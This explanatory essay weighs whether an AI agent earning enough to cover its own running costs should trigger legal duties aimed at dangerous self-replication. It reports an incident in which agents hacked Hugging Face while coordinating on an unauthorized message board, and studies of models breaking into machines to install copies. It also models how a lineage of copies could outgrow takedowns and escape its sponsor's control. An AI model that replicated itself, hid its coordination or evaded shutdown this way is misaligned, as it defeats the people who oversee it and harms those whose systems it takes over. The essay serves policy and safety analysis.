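# Net self-funding of AI agents as a legal threshold for dangerous replication

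## What a self-funding test would measure

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can act over many steps towards a goal. Running one costs money, which is usually paid by a person or organisation called the agent's sponsor. But agents can earn money too, for instance by doing freelance programming. An agent is net self-funding if, over a stated period, it earns at least as much as it costs to run.

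Some writers on AI risk think the point at which an agent earns enough to cover its own costs matters a great deal. Past that point, the agent no longer needs a sponsor to keep running, and it can spend any surplus on running more copies of itself. If these writers are right, the law might use that point as a threshold for imposing a duty or a ban. Judging that idea requires some knowledge of what agents spend money on, what it means to copy one, and where the worry came from.

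### Agents, their bills and their copies

A program called scaffolding sends the model a goal and a description of the available tools. The model returns text, such as a command to open a web page or run some code. The scaffolding carries out the command, adds the result to the record of the work so far, and sends the record back to the model for the next step. After a few hundred rounds of this loop, the agent may have built a working website.

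The forum post *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* gives the example of "Agent A", an engineer's pet project based on the coding tool Claude Code. Agent A takes programming jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and deposits the earnings in a cryptocurrency wallet. Its creator gives it $50 in seed money and leaves it to run on its own. Agent A's runway is how long it could last on the money it holds if it earned nothing more.

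Agent A's most basic expense is inference, which means running the model. It buys inference from the model's provider by the token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word. An agent that had the model on its own machines would pay for chips and electricity instead. Agent A also pays for hosting, which is the rent of the server that stores its scaffolding and files. Its account costs are the fees for the services it needs to work and get paid, such as Upwork's commission.

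Inference can cost much less than the work is worth. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), a calculation for the research group Epoch AI, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens, costing $1 to $10, for a software task that takes a person an hour. A software engineer would have cost $50 to $100. At those prices, $50 of seed money would buy five to fifty attempts. These figures are from October 2025 and have dated quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so an agent that loses money now may break even a year later without getting any better at its job.

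A copy is one separately running instance of an agent, with its own process and memory. A lineage is an agent together with all the copies that descend from it. To copy Agent A, someone, or Agent A itself, only has to put its program, memory and passwords on a second rented server and start the program. The model stays with the provider, whose machines answer requests from both copies and from everyone else.

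That is also why one commercial model already runs as a very large number of copies. The provider loads the same model onto many machines, and each customer's agent runs separately with its own memory. OpenAI serves around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Denain and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, and they converted this into human workers in two ways. If a person processes 240,000 tokens in a working day, a figure they inferred from the speed of human thought, GPT-5's output equals that of 80 million people. If a working day is instead measured by the tokens GPT-5 needed to complete eight hours' worth of software tasks, the figure is 2.4 to 24 million. Their combined estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

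A digital worker in this sense is a quantity of output, so the estimate does not count running processes. It still conveys the scale, which is growing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that the world's capacity for inference more than triples each year. A law that applied to any model with more than, say, ten thousand copies would apply to the most ordinary products in the industry, which is part of the appeal of looking at money instead.

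### Autonomous replication and adaptation

People worried about agents paying for their own copies before any agent could do it. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment and colleagues (2023) studied whether agents could acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to new problems outside the laboratory. They called these abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. They built four simple agents and tested them on twelve relevant tasks, but the agents could complete only the easiest.

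*Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a post from the same circle of researchers, tried to turn the idea into a danger threshold. It describes a hypothetical agent in an unmonitored data centre, with internet access, some money, the source code of its scaffolding and its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model). The agent meets the threshold if, under favourable circumstances, it can fund and create replicas of itself and become plausibly hard to shut down. This involves, first, "making more money than it is spending on its own upkeep and compute".

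Break-even was part of the threshold from the start, as one step among several. The agent also has to buy computing power, install its weights on new machines, and cope with changes a year might bring, such as a website closing or a new system for blocking bots. Its replicas must begin with roughly the resources it began with. This makes the threshold a good deal stricter than net self-funding, because an agent that earns exactly what it spends never saves the money a copy needs to start.

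The two also measure different things. The ARA threshold concerns what an agent could do, which evaluators would estimate with test tasks, ideally before anyone releases the model. The proposed tasks range from opening a cloud-computing account to building a booking website for a simulated Upwork client who offers about $2,000. A self-funding test would use a running agent's accounts to measure what it has already done. A highly capable agent may never earn money because its owner uses it to sort email, while a crude trading program might cover its costs for months without being able to copy itself.

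Later researchers treated obtaining money as one of several abilities that are dangerous in combination. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 test tasks from 2025, covers obtaining resources, getting model weights out of their owner's control, replicating onto new machines, and persisting there for long periods. It found no credible threat of self-replication yet from five leading models of the day, though they succeeded on many of the components. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) likewise lists making money to fund operations alongside acquiring computers, installing copies and adapting to obstacles.

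### The self-sovereign agent

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates the combination into parts and orders them, which makes it useful to someone drafting a rule. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation.

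Such an agent has four properties. *Operational independence* means it can carry out tasks with no human overseeing it in real time. *Resource autonomy* means it can obtain and spend enough money, computing credits or paid services to operate without a fixed human sponsor. *Persistence* means it can move or copy itself between computer systems, so that no single actor can easily shut it down. *Adaptive capability* means it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

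Qu and colleagues then describe four levels leading up to the full set. At Level 1, the agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment. The sponsor can shut it down by stopping the process or revoking its credentials.

Level 2 begins at break-even. The agent holds and spends its own funds, and it satisfies the condition

E[R] ≥ C

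where E[R] is the revenue it can expect over some chosen horizon, such as a day or a week, and C is its total operating cost over the same horizon, from inference down to transaction fees.

Replication first appears at Level 3, where the agent can rent new servers, transfer its keys, policies and memory to them, and resume work without human help. The lineage can outlive any one copy if new copies appear faster than anyone can take them down. Level 4 adds adaptation, where the agent proposes changes to its own strategies and code, tests them, and puts them into use while watching for faults. At that point the agent might carry on even if its developer lost interest or disappeared.

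Under this scheme, a legal test set at break-even would take effect at Level 2, one level before an agent can replicate. A Level 2 agent still depends on a particular host or on an account tied to somebody's identity, and shutting that down stops the agent however much money it has. The test might be a sensible early warning, or it might burden a lot of harmless agents. The levels are also only a roadmap, and nobody has observed a population of agents move through them in this order.

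The inequality also uses *expected* revenue, so applying it requires a forecast. An agent that had one lucky week on a cryptocurrency exchange has not reached Level 2 if it will probably lose money from now on. A regulator or court would mostly have past receipts and invoices. A legal version of the test would therefore have to estimate future earnings from past ones, and it would sometimes include agents that cannot fund themselves and miss others that can.

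### The proposal and its two claims

Under the proposal, a legal duty or ban would take effect when an agent's earnings over a stated period equal or exceed its own inference, hosting and account costs for that period. The duty or ban would not apply to agents still dependent on a sponsor. This is a break-even test. The obvious alternative is a copy-counting test, whose trigger is the number of copies running or made.

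The proposal rests on two claims that need separate arguments. The first is that the danger begins when an agent breaks even. This claim starts from the fact, central to another forum post, *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, that a dangerous agent needs computing power and someone has to pay for it. A human sponsor can cut off the money, but that particular check is gone once the agent covers the bill itself.

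The second claim is that break-even is easier to apply than a count of copies, but both tests require deciding what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that agents copy, split and merge, and that what looks like a single agent is often many instances. Courts and tax offices compare income with spending every day, but they do it for people and companies, where it is mostly clear whose accounts to examine. If Agent A makes nine copies and all ten share one wallet, there could be one set of accounts or ten, and some of the ten may be losing money while the group as a whole makes a profit.

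Break-even might be the right threshold in principle but impossible to verify in practice, or it might be easy to verify but give a regulator little information about the risk.

### Whether any law uses such a test

General searches turn up no law, bill or draft treaty that uses a break-even test, though reading European, Chinese and US state texts and draft treaties one by one might find one. Existing red lines on self-replication are about copying and don't refer to income. Qu and colleagues suggest making it possible to freeze or seize an agent's funds, monitoring for unusual patterns of automated server rental, and adding economic friction for fully automated participants, but they don't propose a rule triggered at Level 2.

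Lawmakers and legal scholars have taken up the more basic question of whether an AI system may own money at all. House Bill 469, introduced in the Ohio Legislature, would deny AI systems legal recognition as entities capable of owning or controlling property, including financial accounts and digital assets. In April 2026 the Ohio House still listed the bill as in committee. If it became law, Agent A could not legally own the money in its wallet. It could still spend that money, because control of a cryptocurrency wallet depends on having the keys, not legal title. A break-even test in such a state would therefore have to refer to funds that an agent controls in fact.

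Others take the opposite approach and would let AI agents run companies. Pearson's *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has offered AI systems a "non-human corporation", which agents would run and in which human shareholders would be optional. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes a more cautious design, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, and its founders would have to disclose who ultimately owns it. Like the break-even test, the proposal starts from the fact that agents need resources, above all computing power, to act. But it attaches legal consequences to the assets, which could be confiscated whether or not the agent was making a profit. An A-corp would also give a regulator an identifiable set of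 assets to examine, at least for agents whose owners chose to register one.

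## Why breaking even might mark the dangerous line, and where it does not

One reason to set the threshold at break-even is that a profitable lineage of agents can keep running after its seed money is gone and spend its surplus on more copies. A lineage that loses money must stop when the seed money runs out, however many copies it has made. Even profitable agents can die out, though, if someone shuts them down fast enough.

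### The limit on a lineage that loses money

Suppose a lineage starts with seed money W, and each copy loses L dollars a day after subtracting anything it earns. Call one copy running for one day a copy-day. Every copy-day uses up L dollars, so the lineage can run for at most

W / L copy-days

before it has nothing left. If Agent A has $50 and loses $2 a day, it gets 25 copy-days. It could run alone for 25 days, or it could make four copies on the first morning and run as a group of five for 5 days. Copying only spreads the same money over more servers. In practice it also uses some up, because each launch has costs of its own.

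This limit assumes that L stays the same, but L may change because inference keeps getting cheaper. Suppose Agent A spends $10 a day, all of it on inference, and earns $8. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, its costs drop to $8 after about 32 days. By then it has lost about $31, so it breaks even with $19 of its seed money left. Its earnings might fall too, since rival agents would also have cheaper inference and could bid lower.

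W can also change. A sponsor who likes what the agent is doing can send another $50, and a generous enough sponsor could keep a money-losing lineage running for years.

### How a surplus turns into copies

Now suppose each copy makes a surplus of s dollars a day. Let K be the price of launching and stocking a new copy, which includes the first month's hosting, any new accounts, and the money the copy starts with. If there are N copies, together they make sN dollars a day, which pays for sN/K new copies. Meanwhile, providers or authorities shut down a fraction d of the running copies each day. This is the takedown rate. The population therefore changes by (s/K − d)N copies a day, which gives

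growth rate = s/K − d

If that number is positive, the population grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69/(s/K − d) days, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

In an invented case, s is $4, K is $120, and nobody shuts anything down. If the copies pool their money, the population grows at 4/120, or 3.3% a day, and doubles in about 21 days. Doubling would take 30 days if each copy had to save $120 alone. Pooling is faster because each new copy starts contributing at once.

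A $4 surplus isn't an outlandish starting figure. Qu and colleagues illustrate their self-sovereign agent with one that earns $5 from online work, such as designing a poster, and pays $0.75 in running costs, so one such job a day would leave $4.25. But their figures are also hypothetical, and finding a paying customer every day is the hard part.

Now suppose providers shut down 4% of the copies each day. A copy then lasts 25 days on average and makes $100 in that time, which is $20 less than the price of a replacement. The population halves every 104 days, even though every copy makes a profit every day it runs.

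With s at $4 and K at $120, small differences in the takedown rate matter a lot:

| Copies shut down each day | What happens to the population | Daily surplus per copy needed to avoid shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 21 days | $0 |
| 1% | Doubles every 30 days | $1.20 |
| 2% | Doubles every 52 days | $2.40 |
| 3% | Doubles every 208 days | $3.60 |
| 4% | Halves every 104 days | $4.80 |
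| 5% | Halves every 42 days | $6.00 |

Qu and colleagues express the same idea without the money. In their scheme a lineage can persist when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies come online and λ_takedown is the rate at which others disappear. If money is the only thing holding the lineage back, λ_spawn equals s/K, and their condition becomes s > dK. Break-even only requires that s be at least zero. The two thresholds coincide when nobody is taking copies down, and they move apart as enforcement improves or as copies get more expensive to launch.

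Money may not be the only limit on how fast a lineage of agents can grow. Qu and colleagues expect online platforms to slow agents down with identity checks, CAPTCHAs and bans on automated accounts. A lineage with plenty of money might still have to wait a week for each new account, in which case s/K overstates its growth rate.

The formula also assumes that the agent spends its whole surplus on copies, but the developer might prefer to keep the money. Qu and colleagues think early self-funding agents are likely to share a wallet with their developers or pay them a kind of tax, because those arrangements give developers a reason to build such agents. If half of the $4 goes to the developer, the doubling time without takedowns rises from 21 days to 42. If all of it does, the agent keeps running but the lineage doesn't grow.

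The size of the market would eventually limit growth, too. In the invented case, ten doublings take about 208 days and turn one copy into 1,024. A thousand copies of Agent A bidding for the same small web-page jobs would drive down the price. If each additional copy reduced every copy's daily surplus by a cent, growth would stop at around 400 copies even with no takedowns.

An agent whose earnings match its costs on average, but vary from day to day, will eventually go broke through bad luck, just as a gambler with limited chips eventually does in a fair game. A reserve postpones this, but only an average surplus gives the agent a chance of avoiding it altogether.

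So agents that live off their own earnings can't begin lasting growth below break-even, and they actually begin it somewhere above that point. This mildly favors the proposed test, which would trigger too early for many agents but not too late for any agent that has to pay for its copies out of its earnings.

### The EternalSeedBox simulation

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, September 2026) tests this arithmetic in a simulation with working software. The program, EternalSeedBox, rents a server, shares freely licensed videos over the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and holds its own Bitcoin wallet. A human starts the first server, and the program is then supposed to pay the rent and set up more servers without help.

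Every twelve hours, each server checks how long its money will last. If it has less than two days left, it sends its remaining Bitcoin to the richest server still running and lets its lease lapse. If it has between two and 30 days left, it buys more server time. If it has plenty, it rents another server, installs the program there, and gives the new server a wallet with some money in it. The servers follow fixed rules and use no AI model, so they aren't agents in the usual sense. This is an advantage for testing the economics, because the results don't depend on how capable a particular model is.

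Under the cautious default rules, a parent must have 90 days of runway left after paying for a child. It buys the child 30 days of hosting and gives it 40% of the Bitcoin that remains after the bills. Dogariu and Pouwelse show that a parent with R days of runway ends up with 0.6R − 6 days, so it needs 160 days to have a child and keep 90. Rent is €98 per 30 days, or about €3.27 a day, so at that minimum a child costs 70 days of rent, about €229. This is K, the price of a copy, in a working design, and more than half of it is money the child inherits.

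Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the program on a private version of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of the marketplace where it would rent its servers. Each simulated day took about 22 seconds.

In the first run, the servers had no income. The original server received €10,000 and used it to build a fleet of 33. All the new servers were created in the first 25 days. The first server stopped running on day 49 and the last on day 153, when the money had run out.

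The outcome fits the W/L limit closely. With no income, each server loses its full rent of €3.27 a day, so €10,000 buys about 3,060 server-days. The median server ran for 90 days, and 33 times 90 is 2,970. The money lasted about five months across 33 servers, but it would have kept the original server running for more than eight years if that server had never copied itself.

The second run added income and lasted 510 simulated days, until the computer hosting the simulation crashed. It started with one server and about €1,000, and had 268 births and 190 deaths. After the initial growth, the population stayed between roughly 40 and 80.

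The servers in this run had no paying customers; a separate program sent them Bitcoin each day. Dogariu and Pouwelse set the payments at ten times the rent, partly because their test network lost about half of all transactions, so the servers still received around five times their rent while the program was paying. The program stopped paying whenever the population reached 60 and resumed when it fell below 40, because the computer couldn't handle many more servers. The rise and fall of the population mostly reflects these starts and stops in payment. Dogariu and Pouwelse say that the run tests whether the machinery works under favorable conditions, and they leave the question of who would pay to future work.

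The second run still shows that a lineage can do well while most of its members go broke, which is a problem for a test that examines one agent's accounts. The median server lived 60 days, less than in the run with no income. Payments were uneven, and most servers started with a modest inheritance and ran out of money before they could build on it. A small number got rich early, lived for hundreds of days, and produced enough children to replace the ones that failed.

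Dogariu and Pouwelse also gave each server a "caution" setting, which its children inherited with small random changes. Cautious servers needed a bigger reserve before creating a child. This was meant to give them fewer children in good times and better survival in bad times. After the first 200 days, the less cautious half had about 50% more children while income was flowing (0.0294 births a day against 0.0198), as expected. But the cautious half died slightly faster during pauses in income. Dogariu and Pouwelse think the pauses were too short for caution to help. In this environment, at least, selection favored the servers that spent their money on copies soonest.

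Servers in the simulation died because they ran out of money, and no hosting company or court shut any of them down. The less cautious servers had a birth rate of 2.9% a day, so a takedown rate of 3% a day would have been enough to outpace them, even in the good times and with an income that no real file-sharing server is likely to see.

### Self-funders that pose little danger

If EternalSeedBox found real customers and one of its servers earned €3.27 a day, it would be net self-funding. With a bit more income, it would start copying itself. Yet it would only share videos whose license allows sharing. It couldn't find a new way to make money, persuade anyone to do anything, or break into a computer. A break-even test would treat it the same as an agent that could do all three.

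The fleet would also be easy to stop, at least as Dogariu and Pouwelse built it. Every server checks an online code repository once a minute and installs whatever it finds there. This is meant for fixing bugs, and they plan to replace it with a voting system, but for now one update from the project's owner could shut down the entire fleet. The fleet also rents all its servers through a single marketplace, SporeStack. If SporeStack cut it off, the fleet could no longer pay for servers, even if it had the money.

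Many useful AI agents would be in a similar position. A company might run an agent that answers customers' questions for a fee, earns several times what it costs, and stops whenever the company wants it to. This agent's profit doesn't fund copies, because it goes to the company's shareholders. Profit can pay for growth, but an agent also needs a reason to spend it on copies, such as an instruction, a rule like EternalSeedBox's, or a goal it picked up in training.

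A supporter of the test could say that harmless self-funders may not stay harmless. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent that adjusts its behavior to keep revenue coming in may discover that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, and may drift toward it even if nobody intended it to. They think good alignment training would make this less likely but would not rule it out.

EternalSeedBox pays €98 a month for a 400-gigabyte server, so storing a terabyte costs about €245 a month, roughly ten times the €20 to €25 that commercial storage costs. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that the fleet can't compete on price. The people with a reason to pay the premium are those whose material other services won't host. A fleet that starts out with freely licensed lectures could end up depending on these customers.

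This is a real concern, but it doesn't single out the break-even point. An agent is under the most pressure to find money when it is losing money and has little left. An agent that comfortably covers its costs from honest work has less reason to turn to fraud than one that can pay only three more days' rent. If the worry is drift towards crime, agents just below the break-even line deserve at least as much attention as those just above it.

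### Dangerous agents that earn nothing

The test also misses agents that are dangerous without earning anything. The simplest case is an agent whose costs a sponsor pays. In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorized shared message board. Because OpenAI supported them, they did not need to earn money to keep running, so a break-even test would have missed them.

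The limit of W/L copy-days is a serious constraint when W is $50, but much less of one when a sponsor provides a large W. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), of the research group Palisade Research, put the rent for hardware that can run one of the smaller models they tested at $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, a sponsor with $1 million could run a thousand copies for three to six weeks even if none of them earned anything. Air and colleagues think that both criminals and groups aligned with governments have reasons to deploy self-copying agents, for instance to collect intelligence or evade sanctions. Such a group may regard $1 million as a normal operating expense.

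An agent can also avoid paying for computing by running on other people's machines. Air and colleagues found that several AI models could break into a vulnerable computer, install a working copy of a model there, and in some cases have the copy do the same to the next computer. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 81% of the attempts in which it didn't refuse, although it was copying another company's freely available model and not itself. A predecessor released nine months earlier had managed 6%. Once the copying was complete, the new copy ran entirely on the victim's hardware, with no rent to pay and no account with a model provider.

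This evidence is limited because the researchers told the models what to do and where to do it, and the target computers were deliberately easy to break into. Air and colleagues add that few computers on the open internet have chips powerful enough to run these models, and that finding ones that are also vulnerable is probably the main obstacle. The experts consulted for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it was too soon to panic. The models' ability to replicate also doesn't show that they would try to without being told to. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations as of December 2025.

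An October 2026 Anthropic study suggests that the need for powerful chips may not last. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether small models could spread across cheap household devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) could already do many of the necessary steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model that anyone can download, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, as did stronger models. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to catch up by the end of 2026, and small models that spread by themselves might be possible soon after.

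*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, complaining that the study's experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. These are fair objections to the claim that AI programs are about to spread this way. They matter less here, because the question is whether an agent could in principle be dangerous without making money, and it seems fairly clear that it could.

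Zhou and Freeman call their hypothetical replicator slow because it might take days to double, but that is fast for a self-funding agent. If it doubled every three days, it would grow by about 23% a day, around seven times the rate in the invented case of $4 and $120. To shrink it, defenders would have to clean up more than a fifth of the infected devices every day, with no central place from which to switch them off. Counting copies would at least reveal this growth. The replicator's accounts would show no income or spending, and whether it broke even would depend on how the law priced stolen computing.

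### Independence from sponsors

Supporters of a break-even test can answer most of these cases by saying that the test is meant only to find agents that no longer depend on a sponsor, and that other laws can deal with the rest. Breaking into computers is already a crime in most countries, whether or not the intruder makes a profit. And if an agent has a sponsor, a court can give orders to that person or company.

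The Hugging Face hack shows why it helps for agents to have a sponsor. Afterwards, Wijk and colleagues were able to spend six days on OpenAI's premises trying to work out what its agents had done and why. If the same agents had been paying their own way from a cryptocurrency wallet, there might have been no premises to visit, and nobody could have handed over the records or cut the agents' budget.

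An agent that pays its bills may also be harder to remove. The owner of a hijacked computer wants it back. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a business to detect an intrusion, which would amount to a takedown rate of about 7% a day if removal followed immediately. A hosting company has no such motive to evict an agent that pays on time and breaks no rules. That agent's takedown rate could be close to zero, the only case where break-even and the growth threshold coincide. The growth formula alone does not show that honest payment protects existing copies, in addition to any surplus funding new ones.

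This is a better argument for the test than growth alone, but it relies on the test to measure independence, and profit measures that only roughly. An agent with enough seed money doesn't need a sponsor even if it never earns anything. In the first EternalSeedBox run, nobody paid a bill after the first day, and the fleet lasted 153 days. A single server with the same €10,000 could have run for eight years. It would have failed a break-even test every day, and a sponsor who regretted starting it would have had no payments to stop.

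The opposite mistake is probably more common. A trading program may count as self-funding because it earns many times its costs, even though its owner holds the keys to its wallet and can switch it off at any time. A regulator could not tell these two cases apart by comparing earnings with costs. It would need to know how long the agent could run on the money it already holds and whether anyone can still stop it.

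## Choosing whose accounts to combine and over what period

A break-even test must specify whose accounts to combine and over what period, because changing either can reverse the result.

### One earner and nine dependents

Suppose Agent A, the freelance programmer from the earlier example, has made nine copies. The original has a good reputation on Upwork and makes $40 a day after paying its own costs. The copies are new there, find little work, and lose $3 a day each, which the original covers. The engineer who started Agent A also runs an unrelated agent that summarizes the news and loses $50 a day.

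| Accounts combined | Daily result | What meets the test |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy separately | One makes $40, nine lose $3 each | The original only |
| The whole lineage | Gain of $13 | All ten |
| Everything the engineer runs | Loss of $37 | Nothing |

If the law treats each copy separately, a duty applies to the original but not to the other nine. Yet those nine don't depend on a human sponsor either, because another agent pays their bills.

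Combining the lineage's accounts solves that problem only while the total is positive. If each of the nine copies lost $5 a day, the lineage would lose $5 a day overall and fall below the threshold. The original would still make $40 a day and could keep running without the others. It would need to abandon only one of them, since $40 exactly covers the losses of the other eight. A regulator could allow for this by testing any group of copies that could survive by itself, but then it would need separate accounts for every copy.

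The operator's combined accounts are the easiest to find, because the operator is a person or company and probably files a tax return. But they show little about any particular agent. If the test used them, every agent run by a profitable company would meet the threshold, even an internal tool with no income, and no agent run by a company with large losses would. If an agent's operator had vanished, there would be no operator's accounts to examine.

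### Three ways to hold the money

A regulator might prefer to look at wallets, since each has a balance and a list of payments. The result then depends on how the developer has arranged the wallets. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that makes copies.

With *independent wallets*, each copy controls its own wallet and keeps what it earns, and the developer neither controls nor receives any of the money. Testing each wallet therefore tests each copy, except that the original has to send each of its dependents $3 a day. All ten copies break even if those gifts count as income, but otherwise only the original does.

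With a *shared wallet*, every copy pays into and draws from one wallet that the developer sets up. Agent A's lineage gains $13 a day, so all ten copies meet the test. But the developer can restrain the whole group by withdrawing money. If the news agent's bills come out of the same wallet, the $13 gain becomes a $37 loss, even though Agent A hasn't changed.

The third arrangement adds a levy. Each copy has a private wallet for its own running costs, and when the balance goes above a set limit, the copy sends part of the excess to a wallet it shares with the developer. Suppose the limit is $300 and the levy is half of anything above it. The original ends January with $800, sends $250 to the shared wallet on February 1, and makes $100 over the rest of the month. If the levy counts as a cost, the original lost $150 in February. It would be more sensible to treat the levy like a dividend, which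 a company doesn't subtract when it calculates its profit, and record a profit of $100.

A wallet test that ignores gifts is roughly backwards as a measure of independence. It covers all ten copies when they share a wallet, even though the developer can still cut off the money, but only one when their wallets are independent and nobody can cut it off.

### The counting problem returns

Testing each copy or lineage separately requires identifying the copies first, which is the same difficulty that made counting copies unattractive. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. Some consult another company's model, and a cluster of cheap agents probes the router and then disappears. A per-copy test would require assigning each of these a share of the bill, although some existed for only a few minutes and none earned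 anything.

Agents may also pay each other. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes programmable wallets through which an agent could automatically allocate fixed percentages of its revenue to different costs, keep a minimum reserve, and hire specialized agents. If an agent hires a stranger's agent to test its code, the fee is a cost, but if it hires one of its own copies, the money stays in the lineage. The two payments could look identical on a bank statement, so an accountant would need to know whether the recipient was a copy.

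Lineages can also be hard to follow over time. Arbel and colleagues compare an agent to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one. Over a year, an agent might receive a new model, new instructions and new memories, with no obvious point where the old agent ended. It may then be unclear whether last spring's profits belong in this winter's accounts.

The A-corp, the AI-run company that Arbel and colleagues propose, would avoid much of this because it would be a legal entity with one set of accounts, however many copies worked for it. An AI could act for the A-corp only by presenting a digital credential, and the AI in charge could give its helpers narrower credentials, such as one that allows spending up to $100. A bank would check the credential without needing to know whether the helper was the same agent as the day before.

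Someone could recreate the problem by registering a separate A-corp for every copy. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each one to discourage this. They also think voluntary adoption won't be enough. An agent whose developer wants no connection with it is unlikely to be registered voluntarily.

### How accountants and tax authorities combine accounts

Company accounting already has a method for combining the accounts of a group. IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* summarizes the standard, under which a parent company presents the income, expenses and cash flows of the companies it controls together with its own, as if they were one business. Moore Global's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* explains that the accountant adds up similar items across the group and cancels out whatever its members owe each other. Applying this method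 to Agent A would remove the $3 gifts, whether or not they counted as income, because the same money would appear as spending elsewhere in the group.

This method transfers well to agents, but the rule for deciding who belongs in the group does so less well. According to ICAEW's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements*, control requires power over the other business, a stake in how well it does, and the ability to use that power to affect the stake. A developer with a shared wallet would usually meet all three. So would the owner of a trading program that only carries out the owner's wishes, because someone who exercises delegated powers on another's behalf doesn't count as the controller.

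When the copies have independent wallets, however, the developer has neither power over them nor a stake in them, and the copies may have no power over each other. In that case there is no parent, and so no group whose accounts can be combined. The control rule therefore works best for agents that somebody still controls, and doesn't work for the agents a break-even test is mainly meant to identify.

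US tax law has a looser rule for deciding when several business activities count as one. Under the rules on "passive" losses, which are broadly losses from businesses the taxpayer doesn't take much part in running, activities can be grouped if they form an "appropriate economic unit". ThinkAdvisor's *How is an activity defined for purposes of the passive loss rules* (2024) lists the five factors for judging this: how similar the businesses are, how far they share control, how far they share owners, where they are, and how much they depend on each other.

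Financial dependence is the useful criterion for deciding whose accounts to combine. Nine copies funded by a tenth copy's earnings are part of the same economic unit, whoever holds the keys to their wallets. Location matters little because the software can move to another country in an afternoon. Similarity could mislead, since thousands of unrelated customers may run nearly identical agents built on the same commercial model.

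The tax rule also leaves room for choice. The IRS's *Technical Advice Memorandum 201634022* (2016) concluded that there might be several reasonable ways to group a taxpayer's activities. Taxpayers can normally choose among them, but the final rules in the Federal Register (1994) let the tax authority regroup activities that don't form an appropriate unit if a principal purpose of the taxpayer's choice was to get around the law. Agent A's engineer would readily choose a grouping that doesn't trigger a duty over one that does. A break-even test would therefore need to set a default grouping or let the regulator choose.

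The most workable default is probably to assess wallets as a group. The regulator would combine two wallets if the same person or agent holds the keys to both, or if money from one regularly covers the other's bills with no work done in return. This would find all ten copies under each of the three arrangements, mostly without deciding what counts as a copy. It would miss copies that cooperate but never share money, and an operator could try to split the accounts to avoid having them combined.

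### What luck does to the result

The second choice is the period. Suppose a trading program loses an average of $2 a day, and its daily results have a standard deviation of $40, so that many days end $40 or so above or below the average. Assume that each day's result is independent of the rest. Over n days, the program's average total is −2n dollars, and the standard deviation of that total is 40√n dollars. The expected loss grows faster than the typical effect of luck, so luck matters less over longer periods. The chance of showing a profit is approximately

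Φ(−√n/20)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Period | Average total | Standard deviation | Chance of showing a profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | −$60 | $219 | 39% |
| 90 days | −$180 | $379 | 32% |
| 1 year | −$730 | $764 | 17% |
| 3 years | −$2,190 | $1,324 | 5% |

The opposite error is equally common for a program that makes an average of $2 a day, which shows a loss in 39% of 30-day periods and 17% of years.

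A day or a week is long enough for the expected revenue in Qu and colleagues' condition but far too short for actual receipts. The losing program would show a profit on 48% of days and in 45% of weeks, so the test would be little better than chance.

The period needed depends on how uneven the income is. If the standard deviation were $4 instead of $40, the losing program would show a profit in only about 0.3% of 30-day periods. An agent that charges a monthly fee for answering customers' questions might have income this steady. One that trades cryptocurrency or occasionally wins a large freelance job is more likely to need the one-year period.

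A long period also introduces survivorship bias. Suppose many people each start a copy of the losing program with $500 and never add more money. After a year, only about a fifth of the copies will still be running, and roughly two thirds of those will show a profit for the year. A regulator who examined only the survivors would see that most had supported themselves that year and conclude that they could continue to do so, even though each still loses an average of $2 a day.

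### The cost of waiting for better evidence

A test that requires a full year of accounts could give an accurate result after the best time to act has passed, because a lineage can grow a great deal in a year. At the 3.3% a day in the earlier invented example, one copy becomes fewer than three after 30 days and about 20 after 90. After a year there would be about 190,000 on paper, although the lineage would almost certainly have run out of customers by then.

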